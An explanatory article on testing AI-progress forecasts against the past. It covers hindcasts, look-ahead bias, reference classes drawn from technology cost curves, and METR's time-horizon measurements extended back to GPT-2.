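# Backcasting AI forecasts further into the past: usable data, reference classes and method choices

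## What a backcast is and what it can test

A backcast compares the output of a forecasting method for some past date with what happened then. People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) need such comparisons because most of the events they care about haven't happened yet, so forecasts of those events can't be scored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It notes that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because AGI has not arrived. A method can still be tested on the past, and one that would have been badly wrong about 2022, or about the 1990s, deserves less trust about 2030.

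Most backcasts of AI progress go back only to about 2019. The measurements behind them begin there, among them the "time horizon" of the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. (Scenario planners use "backcasting" for something else, namely starting from a desired future and working back to the steps that would lead to it.)

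### Three kinds of backcast

In this invented example, someone measures a machine's output, in units per hour, once a year for seven years. Output doubles every year up to year 5 and triples every year after that. The table gives the actual figures and three ways of looking back at them.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 48 | 144 |
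| Backward run from year 7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 16 | 48 | 144 |
| Hindcast from year 3 | | | | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Forecast on record from year 3 | | | | | | | 100 |

A backward run starts from a model of the present and computes what it implies for earlier dates. An analyst in year 7 sees that the last two changes were triplings. Running that rate backward gives 0.2 for year 1, but the machine managed 1, so the present rate cannot have held all along. The blogger and computational physicist titotal did a backward run in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The simulation behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress, moves forward one day at a time, and titotal reversed it by making the timestep negative.

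In a hindcast, or backtest, the analyst picks an earlier date, sets aside all later data, and forecasts years whose outcomes are now known. In a hindcast from year 3, the fitting window (the stretch of data behind the estimate) is the last two changes, both doublings. Continued doubling gives the right figures for years 4 and 5 but less than half the real figure for year 7. Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*

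Checking a track record requires no model. Suppose an engineer in year 3 published a guess of 100 for year 7. Her guess was about 30 per cent too low, but closer than the doubling rule's. It may be impossible to find out how she arrived at it, and since it is only one forecast, she may have been lucky. Muehlhauser (2016) looked at AI's track record in this way, in a short study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that covered past AI forecasts and the field's periods of optimism and pessimism.

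These exercises test different things. The hindcast tests a procedure that anyone could apply again. The engineer's record tests the engineer herself, with whatever she knew in year 3. A backward run tests one particular model against older facts, and a failure counts against the model only if it was supposed to hold in those years. If someone thinks a new motor in year 5 caused the tripling, the backward run's miss for year 1 doesn't count against their view, but they are left with only two yearly changes as evidence for the rate.

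### Why a good fit is not a test

The tripling rule matches years 5, 6 and 7 perfectly, but that isn't evidence for the rule, because the analyst derived it from those years. A doubling rule also matches years 1 to 5 perfectly.

The problem is worse with real data, which are noisier and are fitted with more flexible curves. titotal fitted two superexponential curves (each doubling takes less time than the one before), each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 METR time horizons then available. One, a version of a curve from *AI 2027*, reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030. The other, which titotal made up for the comparison, gives a time horizon of a few months at that date. The difference in fit was negligible, so it gave no reason to believe one curve over the other.

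The oldest data points matter most to a backcast but are the easiest to drop. The AI Futures Project left GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two earliest models in METR's data, off a published graph because it considered their time horizons too short to mean much. Later versions of the graph include them, and titotal says the curve looks worse as a result. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team granted that some of the criticisms were useful for the next model it was building. The choice of model can matter a lot. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes that next model, the improvements since April 2025 moved the team's median date for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, mostly through a better treatment of how AI speeds up AI research.

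A model's errors on the data it was fitted to are also a poor guide to its errors on other data. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies which found that error bars based on fitting errors are too narrow. A hindcast avoids this problem because it scores the model on years that were left out of the fit. Farmer and Lafond add that out-of-sample testing matters most when the form of the model is wrong, which they say we should expect with something as complicated as technological improvement.

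### Look-ahead

A hindcast is reliable only to the extent that it excludes knowledge from after the forecast date. Such knowledge is called look-ahead when it gets in, and it enters through revised data, a model form chosen after the fact, and a forecaster who knows the outcome.

The data series an analyst downloads today may differ from the one available on the forecast date. This is especially likely with capability indices, which give each AI model one score estimated from its results on many overlapping benchmarks (standard tests). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates scores for 179 models and difficulties for 38 benchmarks in a single fit, and cautions that scores from fits to different amounts of data are hard to compare. The paper uses one benchmark to fix the scale's zero point and unit, but a new result from 2025 can still slightly change the estimate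 for a 2022 model. A hindcast "from 2023" that uses today's index therefore contains a little information from 2025.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, took more care. They sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted their methods to the earliest group, tested them on the next, then added that group to the fit and repeated the process. At each step they recalculated their capability index using only the data available up to that point. They also measured capability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. It is harder to remove later information from these ratings, because a rating has meaning only within the pool of models that produced it, and today's pool includes later models. Removing it would require a copy of the leaderboard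 saved at the time.

Hindsight can enter a backcast through the choice of model, even when every number is authentic. An analyst who knows that the invented machine sped up after year 5 will try a curve that speeds up and find that it would have forecast very well from year 3, but nobody in year 3 had a reason to pick that curve. Careful work also has traces of this problem. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs fell by a statistically significant amount over the whole series. Their error figures therefore apply to technologies that turned out to improve, and a forecaster halfway through a series does not yet know whether its technology will be one of them. They also had to set a parameter for how far one year's surprise carries over into the next. They chose 0.63, which reproduced the forecast errors they had observed, whereas a weighted average of estimates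 from the individual technologies gave 0.25. They acknowledge that they estimated the parameter in-sample, and the harm is probably small because there is only one parameter and more than 6,000 forecasts.

A forecaster's knowledge of later events can also bias a backcast. Nobody who lived through 2023 can choose a fitting window or a benchmark as though ChatGPT had never appeared. Researchers can study a similar problem in language models by instructing them to ignore what they know about later events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that when models are told to use only knowledge from before January 2023, their forecasts still reflect later events, such as Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Restricting the evidence works better than asking for ignorance, at least for material that a model looks up. In *Hindcast* (2026), a study of forecasts on resolved prediction-market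 questions, models could search only an archive that stopped at the forecast date, and searching still improved the forecasts of eight of the nine open-weight models. The gains from search in earlier work were therefore not all due to leakage of later information. Even so, *FinForesight* (2026), on financial forecasting, treats it as an open question whether controlled backtests reliably reflect live performance.

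A track record avoids all these problems because the forecast came before the outcome, but usable track records are scarce. Sarma and colleagues note that past predictions about AI were mostly informal, with fuzzy targets and no systematic scoring. And a forecaster who does well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones.

### Why forecasters want more years

Seven yearly values look like a fair amount of evidence. With a fitting window of two changes they allow four hindcasts from year 3, three from year 4, two from year 5 and one from year 6. Farmer and Lafond give the general count for a series of *T* values and a window of *m* changes:

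$$\frac{[T-(m+1)]\,[T-m]}{2}$$

With *T* = 7 and *m* = 2, this gives ten forecasts. For the invented machine, three are exactly right and seven are too low. But all seven misses have the same cause, the change of pace after year 5, so the analyst has seen one surprise and counted it seven times. Real hindcasts have the same problem because their fitting windows and forecast intervals overlap, so their errors are correlated.

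The AI record is similarly thin, and Pimpale and colleagues could make only three test splits. When they scored complete forecasts for frontier models alone, their best method, which predicts a capability index from release date and then benchmark scores from the index, had a root-mean-square error of 0.082 on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1. Using Elo ratings instead of the index gave an error of 0.095, and forecasting directly from release date gave 0.125. They warn that errors from so few points are likely to be noisy, and the gap of about one percentage point between the best two methods is weak evidence for choosing one over the other.

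A short record may also contain only one regime of growth. Had the measurements of the invented machine stopped in year 5, every hindcast would have been perfect, and the analyst could not have known how well the doubling rule works when the pace changes. Sarma and colleagues write that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Some changes are too slow to see in a few years. Farmer and Lafond point to long-run studies of computing that found superexponential improvement, so Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, may be a reasonable approximation only over fifty years or less. They also conclude that breaks in trend do occur among technologies but are not large and common enough to defeat forecasting, which six or seven years of data on one technology could not have shown.

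Forecasters also cannot always use the years they have. Ho and colleagues observe that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. The test is too hard for the older systems, so their scores don't show which was better. This is called a floor effect. Benchmarks that separate today's models tend not to separate the models of a few years ago.

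### Reference classes and the ladder

Forecasters who need more years of data usually take them from things other than AI. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the present one to learn from. Any one case belongs to many reference classes, and different classes lead to different forecasts.

Someone forecasting the price of solar panels around 1960 might naturally have used "new ways of making electricity" as the reference class. That class includes nuclear power, whose first commercial plant opened in 1956. In the price histories that Farmer and Lafond compare, nuclear electricity generally became two or three times more expensive, and coal, an older energy source, shows no long-term price trend over 150 years. By contrast, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Solar cells are also semiconductor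 devices, and a forecast based on that class would have got the direction right but predicted too fast a fall. Transistor costs in the same collection fell by about 40 per cent a year, while solar module prices have fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. Forecasters call reasoning from such a class the "outside view", and they disagree about how far to trust it when no past case is a close match.

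For AI the usual candidates form a ladder, from the narrowest class to the widest.

| Reference class | Data from about | What a forecaster can measure | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models | 2018–2019 | Time horizons, benchmark scores | The recent trend in this one kind of system is the relevant one |
| Learned systems, which get their behaviour from training on data | 2012 | Computation used in training | Language models carry on the growth of earlier neural networks |
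| Computer programs | 1950s | Strength at games such as chess | Hand-written and trained programs improve in comparable ways |
| Technologies in general | A century or more ago | Cost per unit | AI improves as chemicals, transistors and solar panels did |

Each step down the ladder adds years of data, but the data are less similar to what is being forecast. The start dates are approximate. Sarma and colleagues, for example, trace the growth of training computation, roughly fourfold to sixfold a year for frontier models, back to 2010. The bottom rung covers a century, but most series in Farmer and Lafond have only 15 or 20 yearly points, and the longest, for American milk, has 79. Their statistical strength comes from pooling many short series. Pooling relies on an assumption they call key, that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own average rate and volatility.

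The measure of progress also changes from one technology to another. Cost per unit works for electricity, because every kilowatt-hour is the same, but works badly for television sets, which got much better as they got cheaper. AI capability has no agreed unit. A forecaster who uses a century of cost data must therefore decide what in AI corresponds to a falling price, and cannot settle that from the cost data.

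## Hindcasts across many technologies

A forecaster who treats AI as one improving technology among many can draw on thousands of hindcasts of the others. Farmer and Lafond took most of their cost series from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute compiled from published studies. The main criterion for including a technology was whether data were available. Of the 53 series that Farmer and Lafond kept, 39 are labelled "chemical", a group that includes metals such as aluminium. The other 14 include transistors, hard disks, solar modules, DNA sequencing, beer and milk. These technologies improved at very different rates. The cost of sequencing a genome fell by more than half in an average year, and the cost of sodium by about 1 per cent.

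### A random walk with drift

Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$. Farmer and Lafond assume that

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. On a logarithmic scale, a constant percentage fall becomes a constant yearly decrease. The term $n_t$ is a random shock whose standard deviation, $K$, is the technology's volatility. Solar modules have a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, so their price falls by about 10 per cent in a typical year, but under the model it rises in about one year in four.

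A more common method fits a straight line to the log costs and treats every departure from it as temporary, so after an unusually expensive year it predicts a return to the line. A random-walk forecast starts from the latest cost instead. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used straight lines in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, an earlier set of hindcasts that compared six proposed laws of progress on 62 technologies. Farmer and Lafond report that those forecasts were on average less accurate than random-walk forecasts at short lead times.

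To make a forecast, they average the last $m$ yearly changes and continue at that rate from the latest cost. The costs in the middle of the window cancel out, and the estimate depends only on the two ends:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

The forecast can then miss for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year, and after a lead time of $\tau$ years their combined variance is $\tau K^2$. The estimated drift is also a little wrong, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year. The variance of the estimate is $K^2/m$, so the repeated mistake adds $\tau^2 K^2/m$. The expected squared error is the sum:

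$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

At a lead time of 10 years, the term in brackets is 10 + 100/5 = 30 with a window of five changes and 10 + 100/10 = 20 with a window of ten. For solar modules, the typical error is then a factor of about 2.3 with the short window and 2.0 with the long one. Even with an unlimited window, the term would be 10 and the typical error a factor of 1.6, because more past data doesn't remove future shocks.

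A real forecaster doesn't know $K$ either and has to estimate it from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond divide each error by this estimate, which raises the expected squared value:

$$\Xi(\tau) = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The extra factor is 2 for a window of five and 9/7 for a window of ten, so the full values in the example are 60 and about 26. The formula fails at a window of three, and the shortest window that could be tested was four. Dividing each error by its own technology's volatility makes it possible to pool the errors for transistors with those for milk.

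### Thousands of forecasts, far fewer tests

Farmer and Lafond then ran every hindcast that the 53 series allow with a window of five changes, which takes six yearly values. This gave 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them with lead times of 20 years or less. They chose the short window to get as many forecasts as possible, not because it forecasts best.

These totals look less impressive given that the number of forecasts from a series rises roughly with the square of its length. American milk, the longest series, supplies 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, and 1,270 of the 6,391 at leads up to 20 years, or about a fifth. Farmer and Lafond checked that weighting each technology equally does not change the results qualitatively.

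Overlap is a harder problem, as it was for the invented machine. Forecasts of solar prices made in 1995 and 1996 share four of the five changes in their windows. If both look ten years ahead, they also share nine of the ten years they are forecasting. A standard significance test would treat the 6,391 errors as independent and greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

They solve this by simulating the hindcasts with what they call surrogate data. For each technology, a computer generates an artificial cost series of the same length, using the real series' drift and volatility and a process in which the model is exactly true. The researchers run the same overlapping hindcasts on the artificial series and record the errors. Many repetitions (10,000 in one of the tests) show the range of results to expect if the model is right, and the researchers can then check whether the real result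 lies inside it.

The plain random walk failed this test, since actual squared errors were about twice as large as it implies. Costs have some momentum, which makes long-range errors larger, so Farmer and Lafond added the carry-over parameter described earlier. The distribution of errors did not fit with the lower value of 0.25, but it did with 0.63. They had fitted 0.63 to the errors, but this did not guarantee that a single value would work across lead times from 1 to 20 years. It worked at nearly all of them, with errors slightly larger than predicted only at the shortest lead times.

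Forecast errors shrank as the window grew, up to the longest window shown, 16 changes. This would be expected if each technology's drift stays fairly constant, and it is a reason not to discard old data. At lead times beyond 11 years, progress was somewhat slower than forecast, but few series are long enough to provide much evidence on this.

The surrogate procedure simulates each technology separately, so it leaves out shocks that hit many of them together. A jump in the price of oil, for example, would presumably raise the cost of many of the 39 chemicals at once. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) shows how much such shared movement can matter, using data from 42 countries on the cost of solar installations excluding the modules. The national costs fall together so closely that the 42 series amount to only about five independent ones, or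 about 15 after subtracting the global average.

### Experience curves and known production

Costs may fall because producers gain experience, not simply because time passes. Under Wright's law, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the hindcasts using this law for 51 of the 53 technologies. They left out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric cookers, whose production had not grown. In their model, each year's change in log cost is a fixed exponent times that year's growth in log cumulative production, plus noise.

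A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 then requires the amount produced up to 2010. The paper uses the real figures, a common practice that it discloses. This suits a conditional question, such as what solar modules will cost if the world builds a certain number of them. It is look-ahead if the question is simply what they will cost in 2010, because a forecaster in 2000 would not have had those production figures.

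Forecasts under Wright's law were surprisingly only slightly better than forecasts from time alone, even though they used known future production. Lafond and colleagues explain that production of most of these goods grew roughly exponentially, which makes cumulative production a very smooth exponential, almost interchangeable with time as a predictor. Knowing future production therefore added almost nothing to what past growth already showed. For solar modules, log cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year and the Wright's law exponent is −0.380. Their product is −0.121, the same as the average yearly change in log cost.

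Extrapolating costs over time and applying Wright's law give different forecasts when deployment growth changes pace. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, solar and wind would be the only sources of useful energy by around 2036 if deployment kept growing at its current rate, so growth has to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050 if they extrapolate over time, and 12 to 15 dollars if they combine Wright's law with plausible deployment scenarios. They regard the choice between the two methods as an open question.

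Using Wright's law to forecast costs for a calendar date also requires forecasting production, which may be harder. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis on forecasting the spread of energy technologies, Wagenvoort (2026) writes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most critical to cutting emissions. Production forecasts also require choosing a fitting window. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launch costs, forecasts that sending a kilogram to orbit will cost about 300 dollars in 2040, down from 3,800 today, if payloads keep growing at their average rate since 2010. It starts in 2010 because a statistical test indicated that progress sped up around then. Its alternative scenarios use average growth over the last 10 or 30 years.

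A hindcast of AI can have the same flaw. If it starts in 2020 and its inputs include how much computation developers later used for training, it relies on information that nobody had in 2020.

### How the method has done since

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. They made model forecasts from various past years, using both Wright's law and simple extrapolation over time, and compared them with forecasts that experts had given in structured interviews. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

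However, both approaches underestimated progress. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre involved in the work, reports that the median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, at lead times of ten years at most. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is a change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and social and market forces. If so, the five misses share a cause and are closer to one surprise than to five. Progress was faster than forecast here but slower than forecast at the longest lead times in the original study, so a forecaster has no good reason to shift all such forecasts in one direction.

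Baumgärtner and Farmer assess the method, which Farmer helped invent, more favourably. They write that renewable costs have so far typically been within its 95 per cent forecast intervals. The two findings are compatible, because a cost can be inside a wide interval and still be well below the median forecast.

Other researchers object to the simplicity of the curves. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, and finds that several defensible models give materially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate. The models differ, for instance, in how far lessons from one region or design carry over to others. In wind power, turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind costs to level off, which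 a single curve fitted to the total cost would miss. They tested this by withholding the latest years of data and forecasting them.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) does something similar for AI. It splits capability into a base component and a reasoning component, each of which levels off, and forecasts a plateau unless another breakthrough occurs. There are too few AI models to hold any back, so the paper judges its forecasting model by how well it fits the data used to build it, and no hindcast has tested the predicted plateau.

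### What happens when AI joins the class

A yearly AI series from 2019 to 2026 has eight values and seven changes. A window of five changes allows three hindcasts: 2024 to 2025, 2024 to 2026, and 2025 to 2026. The shortest series in Farmer and Lafond's data, for the sweetener sorbitol, also has eight values and supplies three of the 8,212 forecasts.

All three AI hindcasts overlap. A hindcast that shares no yearly changes with any other needs at least six of its own, five for the window and at least one for the outcome. Only seven changes are available, so only one such hindcast is possible. A second will be possible in 2031. If a comparable series went back to 2012, two would be possible today.

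More frequent measurements would not solve this. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a version of METR's time-horizon series with 32 models released between February 2019 and November 2025. In the random-walk model, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points, so all 32 give no better estimate of the long-run rate than those two alone. The additional points do help estimate the volatility.

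Baumgärtner and Farmer faced the same shortage. For the worldwide part of their forecast they had only two short series, one for solar and one for wind, and they wrote that any test on these "would be meaningless". They relied instead on the earlier tests across many technologies. AI forecasters can do the same, and some already do so informally. Sarma and colleagues, for example, argue in favour of extrapolating AI trends partly because similar methods have done reasonably well in neighbouring fields such as computer chips.

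An AI forecast would take its growth rate from AI's own data and its width from the tested distribution of forecast errors for other technologies. Suppose some measure of AI capability has doubled every year for five years, and we want to forecast it five years ahead. Continued doubling gives a 32-fold rise. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster are also more volatile, and their fitted line gives a volatility of about 0.55 for one that doubles each year. With the lead time and the window both at five years, the term in brackets is 10. A range of two standard deviations either side of the forecast then runs from no improvement to about a thousandfold improvement, and allowing for momentum would widen it further. The measure's own volatility might be much lower, but five yearly changes are too few to estimate it well.

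AI forecasters may find such a range absurdly wide. Whether they should accept it depends on whether AI belongs in the reference class, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

Unlike a cost, a capability score has no natural scale. Converting a price from dollars to euros at a fixed rate leaves every yearly change in its logarithm the same, but stretching the upper end of a capability index would make recent progress look faster. The way capability is measured also changes over time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind AI forecasts, found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the old scale and that many repeated observations depended on a small number of sources.

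The best-known AI trends also follow only the frontier. Ho and colleagues, for instance, extrapolate the scores of AI systems that were the best available when they came out. Scores in such a series can never fall, so it leaves out setbacks like the rises in solar prices, which happen in one year out of four under the model. Volatility estimated from records will therefore tend to be too low, and error bars based on it will tend to be too narrow.

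A technology enters the reference class only if somebody thought its costs worth recording for a decade or more, and few people do that for a product that failed. In Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*, the economist William Nordhaus warns that such laws work, almost by definition, only for technologies that survive, and so can't predict the path of very young ones. Lafond and colleagues likewise warn of a "strong sample bias" in their data, which come from examples in the literature. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies for lack of significant improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They also reran the analysis on random halves of the remaining 53, and errors grew with lead time in the same way. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few of the recorded technologies, but it can't show how the method would have done on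 the unrecorded ones.

The AI time-horizon series was selected in a similar way. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), when it was already well known that language models had improved quickly, and measured it back to 2019. If progress had stalled in 2021, probably nobody would have built the series.

A forecaster could also choose a narrower class by asking which traits make a technology improve quickly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a procedure for this by Sievert and colleagues (2024). They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising, then took learning rates from past technologies with similar ratings. In a check against the history of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges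 overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. The test covered only three energy technologies, and it is not obvious which traits they share with a language model. But the procedure would at least require an AI forecaster to explain why AI should improve at a rate similar to that of one past technology, such as transistors, rather than another, such as beer.

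## Extending measured AI capability back before 2023

Researchers can also extend the record of AI capability further back by testing old systems now. Most well-known language models of recent years still exist or have close substitutes, so researchers can run them on tests written after their release. The first version of METR's time-horizon series started in 2023, and METR later used this method to extend it back to GPT-2 in 2019.

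### How METR got back to 2019

To estimate a time horizon, METR runs a model several times on each task, marks every attempt as a success or a failure, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task and $h$ is the model's time horizon. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50 per cent. The exponent $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of $h$ against release date, and the slope gives the doubling time.

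*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the exploratory version in an appendix. METR had two sets of tasks at that point. HCAST has software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks of about eight hours each. Nine models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months. Only two of the nine, both versions of GPT-4, came out in 2023. When METR used only the 2024 models, the doubling time fell to about three months. METR concluded that no extrapolation from these data would be robust.

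Older models would help settle the rate, but GPT-3 failed every HCAST task and GPT-3.5 passed about 1 per cent. METR therefore wrote Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), a set of 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. With SWAA added, the shortest task in the combined collection takes under two seconds, down from one minute.

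Such short tasks are hard to time with METR's usual set-up, which adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead. METR therefore built a separate web app and timed its own staff, counting only the time spent reading the question and answering it. The task writers wrote 71 tasks and dropped those that more than one person had failed. They worked without seeing any model's results, which matters in a backcast because someone who had seen GPT-2's answers could, even unintentionally, choose tasks that put GPT-2 on the expected line.

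| Model | Success on SWAA | Success on HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | Not run, counted as 0 |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% |

Neither SWAA nor HCAST could have covered the whole period alone, because SWAA barely separates GPT-3.5 from o1 and HCAST can't separate GPT-3.5 from anything older. Even together they have few tasks that take humans between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes, which METR acknowledges as a weakness. GPT-3.5 passes nearly all the shorter tasks and fails nearly all the longer ones, so its horizon is somewhere in that range, where the data is sparsest.

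METR had to make some other compromises. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR ran two later models that OpenAI advertises as equivalent, and plotted them at the originals' release dates. If the substitutes are better than the originals, the early horizons are too long. GPT-2 can't take in enough text to work with METR's agent software, so METR gave it zeros on all the longer tasks because the much stronger GPT-3 scored zero there. Removing these zeros made a negligible difference. Some SWAA tasks offer four options, so a model that guesses gets a quarter of them right, which the formula above ignores. METR says this affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3 and doesn't meaningfully change its results. All three pre-2023 models come from OpenAI.

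The extended series runs from GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Its doubling time is 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240. The doubling time for the 2023–2025 models, measured without SWAA, is 172 days, and METR considers the difference within the margin of error.

METR also extended the 172-day trend into the past and checked it against measurements of older models, which is unusual for AI backcasts. Counting back from o3 at 172 days per doubling gives a horizon of about 0.75 seconds in February 2019, when GPT-2 came out. GPT-2's measured horizon was 2 seconds, less than three times as long. Doubling every three months would give about 0.2 milliseconds, which is too short by a factor of about 10,000. The older measurements therefore rule out a three-month doubling time for the whole period, though not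 for 2024 alone.

### The floor below GPT-2

Suppose a forecaster wants to go back to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. The start of 2012 is a little over seven years before GPT-2, or about 12.6 doublings at 207 days each. Halving 2 seconds that many times gives a third of a millisecond.

Nobody can write a task that takes a person a third of a millisecond, because people need about a fifth of a second just to react to a flash of light. Going from 2 seconds down to a fifth of a second is only 3.3 doublings, or less than two years at this rate. So even a perfect set of very short tasks would extend the series back only to about 2017.

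The systems of 2012 also did different tasks. The best-known ones sorted photographs into categories and could not have read a question about files. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, by one of the original paper's main authors, METR reported that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. The "time horizon" of an image classifier would depend almost entirely on which tasks the analyst counted.

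METR's formula also shows why running more attempts on tasks that are too long can't fix the floor effect. METR finds that models' 80 per cent horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons, which implies a $\beta$ of roughly 0.8 to 1. With $\beta$ at 1, a model with a one-second horizon passes a one-minute task 1 time in 61, and a model with a tenth-of-a-second horizon passes it 1 time in 601. In a hundred attempts, the first model will probably pass once or twice and the second not at all. But the first could easily fail every attempt too, and in practice a few flukes or badly specified tasks would obscure the difference.

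When early systems score zero because their horizons are too short for a test to register, the fitted slope depends on how the analyst treats those zeros. For example, a horizon might double every year, from 1 second in year 1 to 64 seconds in year 7, on a test that can't register anything below 8 seconds. If the analyst leaves out the first three years, the fitted rate is right but the record is only four years long. If the analyst enters 8 seconds for those years, the fitted doubling time is two years instead of one. The series is also flat until year 4 and then rises, which looks like an acceleration but is caused by the test's floor.

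Errors in the time estimates for easy tasks can also make progress look too fast. METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source software with annotators' estimates of how long each would take. METR assigned 3.9 minutes to repairs in the "under 15 minutes" group, but when it timed people on four of them, they took between 8 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. The low estimates for easy tasks made the weaker models' horizons too short. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 8.6 minutes on METR's own tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks, and METR thinks the bad estimates for easy tasks are a likely reason for the difference.

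### How the start date changes the rate

In January 2026 METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision with more tasks and newer models. The doubling time was about 196 days for the series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Forecasters using the same METR measurements can therefore disagree by more than a factor of two about the current rate just because they start their fits in different years.

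Counting back from o3's 110 minutes to GPT-2 at the 196-day rate gives 2.3 seconds. This was bound to be close to the measured 2 seconds because GPT-2 was part of the fit. The 131-day rate gives 0.04 seconds, and the 89-day rate gives 0.15 milliseconds. These misses don't refute the faster rates if the trend changed around 2024, but they leave only the years since then as evidence for the 89-day rate.

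A rough check using three points from METR's 2025 paper suggests that poor measurements of the old models could explain the change only if the error were large, even for a weak measurement. The horizon doubled every 216 days from GPT-2 to the GPT-4 of November 2023, and every 143 days from there to o3. For the two rates to be equal, GPT-2's true horizon would have to be about 0.12 seconds instead of 2. METR concedes in its note that SWAA is lower in quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, but argues that it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3. With a line through GPT-2 and o3 alone, the doubling time would be 165 days in the first case and 203 in the second, and it would vary somewhat less in a fit to all the models.

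Errors at the recent end of the series could also create a false acceleration. For most of the longest tasks, human completion time was estimated rather than measured. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR calculates that 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are the most likely to have been overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best recent models. One very uncertain correction lowers these horizons by about 30 per cent, and METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent.

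These errors have little effect on the rate. A horizon that doubles every 89 days doubles about eight times in two years. Cutting the last value by 60 per cent removes about one and a third of those doublings, which lengthens the doubling time to roughly 106 days. After the January figures, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, or about a third of a doubling. METR believes that the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction for a single model. But an unusually hard or easy set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together, so METR is more confident in the slope than in any one horizon.

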